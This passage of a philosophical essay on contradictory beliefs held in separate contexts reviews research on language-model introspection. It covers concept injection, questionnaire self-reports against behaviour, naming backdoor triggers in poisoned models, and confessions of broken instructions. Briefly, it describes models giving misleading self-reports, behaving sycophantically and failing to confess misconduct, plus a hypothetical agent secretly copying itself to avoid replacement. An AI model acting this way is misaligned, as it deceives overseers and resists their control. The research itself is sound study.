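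He also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a penalty for whatever the trader could win. The trader's average profit across formats fell to 4.1 per cent, compared with 11.6 per cent after similar training without the penalty, and the model's accuracy on factual questions did not fall. Training was less reliable with 7 billion parameters, and the model's accuracy collapsed in one run out of four. At both sizes, the trader was an outside check during training because it compared prices from contexts that the model processed one at a time.

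A complete check for sure losses is NP-complete. It becomes feasible if the trader may combine only a fixed number of bets, but a trader limited to two would miss Tessa's problem.

### Inconsistencies worth keeping

In the preface paradox, which David Makinson introduced in 1965, an author believes every claim in her book but also believes that at least one of them is false. In Lai's version, the author is a historian named Anna.

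Suppose the book makes 300 independent claims, and Anna is 99 per cent sure of each. The probability that all are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so she should be about 95 per cent sure that the book contains a mistake. A trader could not guarantee a profit against her, because all these probabilities come from one coherent calculation. The inconsistency appears only when she counts everything above, say, 90 per cent as a plain belief.

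Lai denies that Anna is rationally inconsistent. If her beliefs belong to separate fragments, he argues, the demand that they all be consistent does not apply to her. If they form a unified whole, she is aware of every claim and its justification at once, so she has no good reason to think one of them is false.

Neither half of this argument is convincing. Anna's 301 beliefs cannot all be true, even if no one may demand that she be consistent, so dividing them into fragments could at most excuse the inconsistency. Even a perfect memory would not protect her from misleading documents. Lai replies that taking such possibilities seriously leads to scepticism about everything, since a thief might have emptied a room we have just left. But about one in a hundred claims like Anna's turns out to be wrong, so she can expect a mistake without considering far-fetched possibilities.

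The philosopher Peter Klein, as Lai reports, takes the opposite view. He thinks it can be rational to believe each member of a large inconsistent set, and even praiseworthy, because it shows that one is open to new evidence. The limit on coherent probabilities supports him about large sets. If *N* claims cannot all be true, their average probability is at most (*N* − 1)/*N*. This limit is over 99.6 per cent for Anna's 301 beliefs, so the inconsistency gives her hardly any reason to doubt a particular claim, but it is only two-thirds for Lewis's three beliefs, which gave him good reason to check them.

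Besides size, it matters whether and when an agent will use the inconsistent beliefs. Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, gives the example of someone who picks up inconsistent beliefs about welding from a lecture and will never think about welding again. Resolving them would be a waste of effort. Johnston adds that other inconsistencies need resolving by a deadline. If the same person took a job as a welder, they would have to find out which belief was right before lighting the torch. And if Anna had written a handbook of drug doses, she should check it again before publication, even though she couldn't say which of the 300 doses she doubted.

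### Systems that keep track of their contexts

Engineers have built systems that can keep working when their beliefs contradict each other. In 1979, Jon Doyle described a *truth maintenance system*, a program that records the reasons for each conclusion another program reaches. When the reasoning program derives a contradiction, the truth maintenance system traces it back to the assumptions behind it and withdraws one of them, along with every conclusion that no longer has any support. If a program gave up the belief that Nassau Street runs east–west, it would automatically give up the conclusion that the sun sets at one end of the street.

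Johan de Kleer's 1986 version doesn't have to choose which assumption to give up. It labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions that support it, and keeps a list of the sets it has found inconsistent. Given Lewis's beliefs, it could record that the two compass directions and the parallel tracks can't all be right, and keep reasoning from any two of them. A person who recognises a contradiction and can't yet resolve it does something similar if she remembers not to rely on all the beliefs at once. The weakness of both programs is that they manage contradictions the reasoning program has already derived, and don't search for new ones.

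In 1984, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge in a form that computers could use. Cherniak reports Lenat's early estimate that it would take about 300 programmer-years and a decade, but work continued for much longer. Cyc divides its knowledge into *microtheories*, each with its own assumptions. Each microtheory is supposed to be internally consistent, but different microtheories may contradict each other. For example, one about the real world can contain the claim that there are no vampires, while another about *Dracula* contains the claim that Count Dracula is a vampire.

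Cyc's microtheories are labeled compartments. A question to Cyc specifies a microtheory, and the system answers from that microtheory and any more general ones it inherits from. The engineers can therefore see which assumptions an answer depends on, whereas Lewis couldn't see which of his he was relying on when he pointed across the street. The labels also prevent some false reports of contradiction, such as between a claim about vampires in a novel and a claim about the real world. But if two microtheories mistakenly contradict each other about the real world, and no question ever draws on both, the contradiction can go unnoticed, as Lewis's did.

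*Multi-context systems* link contexts explicitly through *bridge rules*, which determine what one context must accept when another contains certain beliefs. Each context has its own beliefs and possibly its own logic. In Lewis's case, if the street context contains a direction for the street and the belief that the railway is parallel to it, a bridge rule might add the same direction for the railway to the train context. The train context would then contain both "the railway runs north–south", which it already held, and "the railway runs east–west", so the conflict would appear there.

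Whoever writes these rules has to decide in advance which contexts affect one another. A mistaken rule, such as one that treats two railways as the same, can create a conflict between beliefs that were both correct. If no rule connects the street with the train, both contexts remain consistent and the system shows no sign of trouble.

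## Can a system report what it believes or does in another context?

Lewis could have found his mistake on Nassau Street, without boarding the train, by correctly answering the question "Which way would you point to show north if you were on the train?" But on the access view, he would have answered from his street beliefs. To answer correctly, he would have had to know about a belief that wasn't guiding him at the time.

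### Knowing oneself as an observer would

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often know no more than a bystander about why they act as they do. In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it had affected them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour with plausible theories about what influences people in general, which an observer could apply just as well.

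The best reply is that the shoppers knew what they had chosen and were wrong only about the cause of their choice. Even Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know more than observers do about their own sensations, evaluations and plans. This kind of knowledge matters for finding contradictions, because Lewis needs to know that he thinks the trains run north, but not why he thinks so.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers goes further in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), where he argues that people learn even their own beliefs by interpretation. In his view, people have direct access to what they sense, imagine and say to themselves, but they have to infer their beliefs from this, much as they infer what others believe from what those others say and do. They infer their own beliefs so quickly that they don't notice doing it.

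The philosopher Alex Byrne describes a method that seems to give people more than this. To find out whether she believes the bakery opens on Mondays, Clara can think about the bakery instead of about herself. An observer can't learn what Clara believes this way, because he would learn only what he believes himself. So she has privileged access to her belief, even if she has no inner sense that scans her mind. Carruthers could answer that the thought "it opens on Mondays" reaches her as a sentence in her head, which she still has to interpret as a belief and not a passing idea. But this account seems strained, because Clara can answer the question so easily.

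Byrne's method doesn't help Lewis find the belief he holds on the train. If he asks himself on the street whether he believes the trains run north, he thinks about the trains and concludes that they run east–west. He would do better to infer the belief as an observer would, by remembering which way he pointed on the train. This still counts as detection from inside, so people can discover contradictions between what they believe in different contexts even if Carruthers is right that they have no direct access to their beliefs.

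A language model usually begins each conversation with no memory of the others, so it has no past behaviour to interpret unless someone shows it a record. It could guess how it behaves from what it has read about language models, but so could anyone else. Felix Binder and colleagues found evidence that models can do better than such guesses. A model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour, as Lederman and Mahowald report in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026).

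Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the first model may have done this by simulation, working out how it would respond and reporting the result. Lewis would do something similar if he imagined the train vividly enough to bring back the beliefs he has there. That might reveal the conflict, but he would have re-entered the other context in his imagination.

### Planting a thought

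Researchers can check a model's reports about itself more directly by changing its internal state and asking about the change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) does this with *concept injection*. A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes as it processes text. Lindsey recorded the activations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as it read text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a comparison text. He then added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. The model said at once that it did, and that the thought seemed related to loudness or shouting.

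When Lindsey injected concepts into Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 at the best layer and strength, the models reported the injection about 20 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 did so before it had written anything that would reveal the injection. This timing matters because a model with an injected thought tends to start writing about it, and could then infer the injection from its own words.

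Lindsey counts a model's description of its own state as introspection only if the description is accurate and depends on that state. This dependence must be internal, not based on reading what the model has already written. The model must also represent the state as its own. If researchers push a model towards the word "love" and it completes the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love", the answer is accurate, but the model may not have registered the state before producing the word. Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments don't directly show that models meet this last requirement.

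In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model said the word was an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the reply, it accepted the word as intentional. It seems to have checked its earlier state, as Lewis would need to do to compare two moments. However, both moments were in the same conversation, and the model could still draw on its earlier activations.

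### Noticing, naming and locating

Singh and colleagues object that a model could pass Lindsey's test just by detecting that something is unusual. To test this, they added trials without any injection, in which they instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Lindsey's results had mostly replicated in two openly available models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, but these models often described the new prompts as injected thoughts too. Even when they could choose "manipulation of the text" as an answer, the models couldn't reliably tell it apart from an injected thought.

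This undermines the claim that these models recognised interference with their activations. Singh and colleagues note that the models may still be able to introspect, because a person can know what she is thinking without knowing what caused the thought. Still, an agent that detects only that something is odd learns little about what it believes.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined a test closer to contradictory beliefs. Models read false claims, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and tried to predict from examples how strongly their activations would favour Paris or Rome. Choosing from three categories, Llama 3 70B correctly classified the strength of its leaning towards Paris 46 per cent of the time and towards Rome 54 per cent. But a simple classifier that had only "France" and "Rome" as input, and none of the model's later processing, scored 50 and 55 per cent. The model could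 therefore have done this well without using information about its internal state. To show privileged access, it would have to predict more accurately than an observer given the same text.

Lederman and Mahowald measured separately whether a model notices an injected concept and whether it can identify it. They injected 821 concepts into two much larger models. At the best layer for detection, Qwen3 235B reported an injected thought in 53.9 per cent of its usable replies, but it named the right concept at most 13.9 per cent of the time at any layer. Neither model reported an injected thought in any of the 80 trials without an injection. Three-quarters of the specific wrong concepts Qwen named were "apple".

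If Qwen had been reading the injected thought imperfectly, its mistakes should have been related to the thought, such as "ocean" for "river". But its wrong answer "apple" has nothing to do with most of the concepts. Stopping the injection before Qwen began its reply hardly affected how often it detected something, but made it much less likely to mention the concept, at least when the injection was in the middle or later layers. So the correct names seem to have come largely from the continued injection pushing Qwen towards the word. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who had made a choice but invented an explanation for it.

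Even a report that something is wrong can be misleading. With one strong injection setting, Qwen also claimed 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported an injected thought more often at that setting, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain the whole result.

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, appeared to detect injections with up to 97.3 per cent accuracy. But the injections increased its tendency to answer "yes" just as much when it was asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The researchers then asked the model where the injection had occurred, because a bias towards "yes" couldn't produce the right answer. It picked the correct sentence out of ten up to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

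### Information that never reaches the answer

Locating a disturbance is impressive only if the information is hard to find. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the activations of the OLMo 3 32B model at the end of its prompt to identify which of nine sentences they had altered. Even when the model was untrained and its parameters were random, the probe was right 37.2 per cent of the time, compared with 11.1 per cent for guessing.

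Early in training, the probe was 98.3 per cent accurate while the model's own answers were still at chance. By the end of training, the model's answers were 89.6 per cent accurate. It had learned to report something that was already easy to read from its activations. This is a real ability, but it gives little reason to expect that the model can report a belief it isn't using.

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) found an even wider gap between the information in a model's activations and the information in its answers. He altered the internal processing of eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers were no better than chance, but a probe of the activations detected whether he had intervened with 95.8 per cent accuracy in one model and 75 per cent in another. One model always gave the same answer, but with less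 confidence when its processing had been altered, so some of the information affected its confidence but not its answer.

Ferrara's result conflicts less with the more positive ones than it seems to. His models were smaller than Lederman and Mahowald's, and success also depends heavily on details such as the layer of injection. Rubin and colleagues' model located 89.6 per cent of injections at the first layer but only 37.7 per cent of equally strong ones a few layers later. All the experiments question the model about the conversation it is having. If Lewis had an equivalent ability, he would know what he was thinking on the street, but not what he would think on the train.

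### The same questionnaire in one conversation and in two

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested whether models' descriptions of their own behaviour hold in a different conversation. They gave 11 models questionnaires about four kinds of behaviour, then tasks that measured the same behaviour:

- *Risk-taking*, in a card game.
- *Sycophancy*, here meaning a tendency to go along with other people's answers.
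- *Honesty*, from how the model stated and revised its confidence.
- *Implicit bias*, from how readily it made stereotyped associations.

The task sometimes followed the questionnaire in the same conversation and sometimes came in a new one, without the questionnaire. Kocielnik and colleagues never told the models to be consistent. They repeated each test about 54 times per model with different settings and instructions, and measured whether a model behaved differently when it described itself differently. A correlation of 1 would mean its behaviour followed its self-reports perfectly, 0 that they were unrelated, and −1 that they were exact opposites.

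| Behaviour | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour with and without the questionnaire in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The link between self-report and behaviour mostly survived for honesty but disappeared for sycophancy. For risk-taking, it was weak to begin with. For implicit bias, it was stable but inverse, so a model that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias tended to show more of it. An observer who knew this could still predict the model's behaviour from its answers, but the model's own description would be consistently misleading if taken at face value.

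The sycophancy results are the most revealing, because the models' self-reports stayed fairly similar in the two contexts (0.59) while their behaviour changed. It reversed in Qwen 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, where the correlation between sycophancy with and without the questionnaire was between −0.89 and −0.96. The settings and instructions that made these models most sycophantic after the questionnaire made them least sycophantic without it.

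Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire influenced the behaviour. Asking a model to assess a way of acting was often enough to make it act that way. Its answers then served less as a description of itself than as instructions it followed later in the conversation. This is a serious problem for anyone looking for contradictions, because asking a model about its behaviour can remove an inconsistency that would have shown up elsewhere.

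But the collapse may be only partly a failure of self-knowledge. If sycophancy depends so heavily on what a conversation contains, the models may have had no general level of sycophancy to report. It would have been fairer to describe the later conversation to the models in detail and ask how they would act in it.

Even a detailed description of a situation may leave out what matters. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) imagine a questionnaire that asks a model whether it would secretly copy itself to avoid being replaced. In a real workplace, an agent built on the same model would see messages about lunch, an email announcing the new version and a folder of instructions. Nothing there would frame the situation as a choice about copying itself. The model might answer the questionnaire sincerely but fail to connect its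 answer with what it saw at work.

Individual models also differed widely from the averages. When Kocielnik and colleagues combined the tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link between self-reports and behaviour across conversations. Giving models a character to play made their self-reports steadier but didn't restore that link. General personality questionnaires, which ask about traits such as agreeableness, barely predicted behaviour even in the same conversation.

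A correlation also doesn't show whether a model's self-reports are accurate overall. If a model always reported being half as sycophantic as it was, its reports would still correlate perfectly with its behaviour. And the correlation may arise because training affected both the questionnaire answers and the task behaviour, without the model using any information about its behaviour to answer the questionnaire.

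### Naming a cue that isn't there

Some models behave normally until a particular word or phrase appears in the prompt, and then do something different. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked whether such models could name that word or phrase when it was absent from the prompt. This is like asking someone on Nassau Street which surroundings would change her mind about where north is.

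The experiment tested models of seven and eight billion parameters with five different cues. Each model made five guesses, and its score was the proportion of matching words in its best guess, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect answer. Before special training, no model scored above 0.008. In a separate test, two models with 200 guesses each scored only 0.02 and 0.042, even after practice at inferring prompts from responses.

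This resembles the reversal curse, since the models couldn't work back from the behaviour to the cue. Shen and colleagues note that earlier researchers had more success with larger models and simpler cues, so the failure may not be universal.

The researchers then trained the models to do better. They tried each cue a model proposed on a copy of that model, and rewarded the model if the copy's behaviour changed. Scores rose to between 0.54 and 1. One of the lower scores was for a shortened version of the cue that still worked, so the models' actual performance was better than these scores. In four of the five cases, the models failed almost completely for a period, then suddenly succeeded.

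Shen and colleagues call the result self-awareness, but the evidence for this is weak. Each model had one cue to find and received feedback on its guesses. Once it guessed a good answer, it could learn to repeat it without using any knowledge of itself. A better test would give the trained model a new cue and ask it to identify that cue without further feedback.

### Does trained self-knowledge come from inside?

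In 2025, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answers with a *confession*, a separate account of whether it had obeyed its instructions. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty, so admitting a fault didn't lower the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases.

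The 4.4 per cent rate depends on how often the model misbehaved as well as how often it confessed. If it had broken its instructions in 10 per cent of cases, it would have failed to confess in nearly half of them. A model writing a confession can also reread what it has just done. Confessions may therefore help expose misconduct in the present conversation, but they don't show that a model could report what it would do in another.

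An *introspection adapter* addresses learned behaviour more directly. It is a small set of extra parameters added to a model to make it describe its own habits. Researchers train one adapter on many copies of the model, each with a different known habit, and then attach it to a copy whose habits they want to discover. This copy has no conversation to reread, so an accurate description would have to come from what it has learned.

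Even if an ability like this comes from outside, an agent can still use it to check itself. People also learn from others how to examine themselves. If a teacher had taught Lewis to compare his beliefs about directions, and he later used the method to find his mistake, he would still have found it himself. Whether a check is internal depends on where the information comes from when the agent makes the report.

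Training can help a model detect its own contradictions if it teaches the model how to report its states, but not if it only supplies the answers. Researchers can test which the model learned by changing what it believes or does after training ends. If its report changes to match without new feedback, it has learned more than a fixed answer.

Ferrara's trained model passed a test of this kind. After learning to report one type of internal disturbance, it correctly classified 100 trials with disturbances it hadn't seen in training and 100 trials with none. But it had learned to report disturbances, not beliefs. Shen and colleagues' models might pass a similar test with new cues, but their published results don't show that they would. An introspection adapter would pass if it described a habit that the copy acquired after the adapter's training ended.

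### Reports that no one trained

The strongest evidence for self-report across conversations comes from a model that was not trained to report. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models to choose on behalf of 100 made-up characters, including Gregor Samsa, who was buying a washing machine. They gave each character random preferences over five features, such as noise and price, and rewarded choices that fitted these preferences. The model was never given a description of Gregor's preferences.

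In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how much weight Gregor gave each feature, so they could compare its answer with the weights implied by the model's earlier choices. The model couldn't see those choices, and because the preferences were random, it couldn't use common sense about washing machines to work out the answer.

At one point in its training, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters made choices that had an average correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences of Gregor or another character. The correlation between its choices and its descriptions of them was only 0.25. Later these figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83. The model's descriptions had improved much more than its choices, although no one had rewarded it for accurate reports.

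Atkinson and colleagues looked inside the model for an explanation and found signs that information about the preferences had moved to earlier layers, where the processes that put information into words might be able to use it. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers of a smaller model. It then described its choices markedly better than when they also trained later layers.

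They also compared 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported. In the more accurate reporters, the parts that mattered for choosing overlapped more with the parts that mattered for reporting, with an average similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in the others. This makes it more likely that the accurate reports drew on the same information as the choices, rather than matching them by coincidence.

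The inaccurate reporter shows that information can guide a model's choices even when the model can't describe it. The accurate one shows that further training can sometimes make the model able to describe it. But this ability may be narrower than self-knowledge, because the model was describing what Gregor wants and might have stored this as a fact about Gregor rather than about its own behaviour. It also had only one set of preferences for him, so it had no contradiction to find. Smaller Qwen models ended up choosing well but describing their choices poorly, so the effect also depended on model size.

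### A test with two copies of a model

An experiment on true cross-context access would keep the separate conversations and random facts but add conflicting beliefs. Researchers could invent 200 museums and teach a model an opening date for each in English and in German. The two dates would match for only half the museums. For the other half, the researchers would first use the tests for separate beliefs described earlier to make sure the model relied on a different date in each language.

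They would then start a new conversation in English and ask, "Which year would you give if someone asked you in German?" A model that could use only its English beliefs would repeat the English date and be right about 100 museums. To show that it could also use its German beliefs, it would have to give the German date for museums where the two dates differed.

The best control would be a second copy of the model. Both copies would say in English, with equal confidence, that a museum opened in 1890, but one would have learned 1890 in German and the other 1910. If they answered differently when asked in English what they would say in German, the difference would have to come from what they had learned in German. An observer who saw only their English answers about the date couldn't tell the copies apart. Lewis and a double who shared his street beliefs but not his train beliefs would need to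 pass the same test.

After any training in self-report, the researchers should also change some of the dates the model gives in German and see whether its English reports of them change too. This would test whether the model had only learned a list of answers about itself. They would have to make sure that the new German training didn't also change the dates the model gives in English.

A model might still get around the test by translating the question into German, answering it and translating the answer back. This would reveal the conflict, but only by re-entering the German context. Preventing the model from writing out its reasoning would stop it from doing this openly, but it could still do it silently, so the researchers would have to look for signs of this in its activations. They could also interfere with the steps it uses to answer German questions. If its English reports about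 its German answers stayed accurate, it must have another way to get the information.

Finally, they would ask the model whether its English and German dates agree. Half the pairs would match, so a model that always answered "no" would be right only half the time. To do better, it would need to distinguish matching dates from conflicting ones. A model might give the correct German date when asked and still fail this test if it had never compared that date with the English one.
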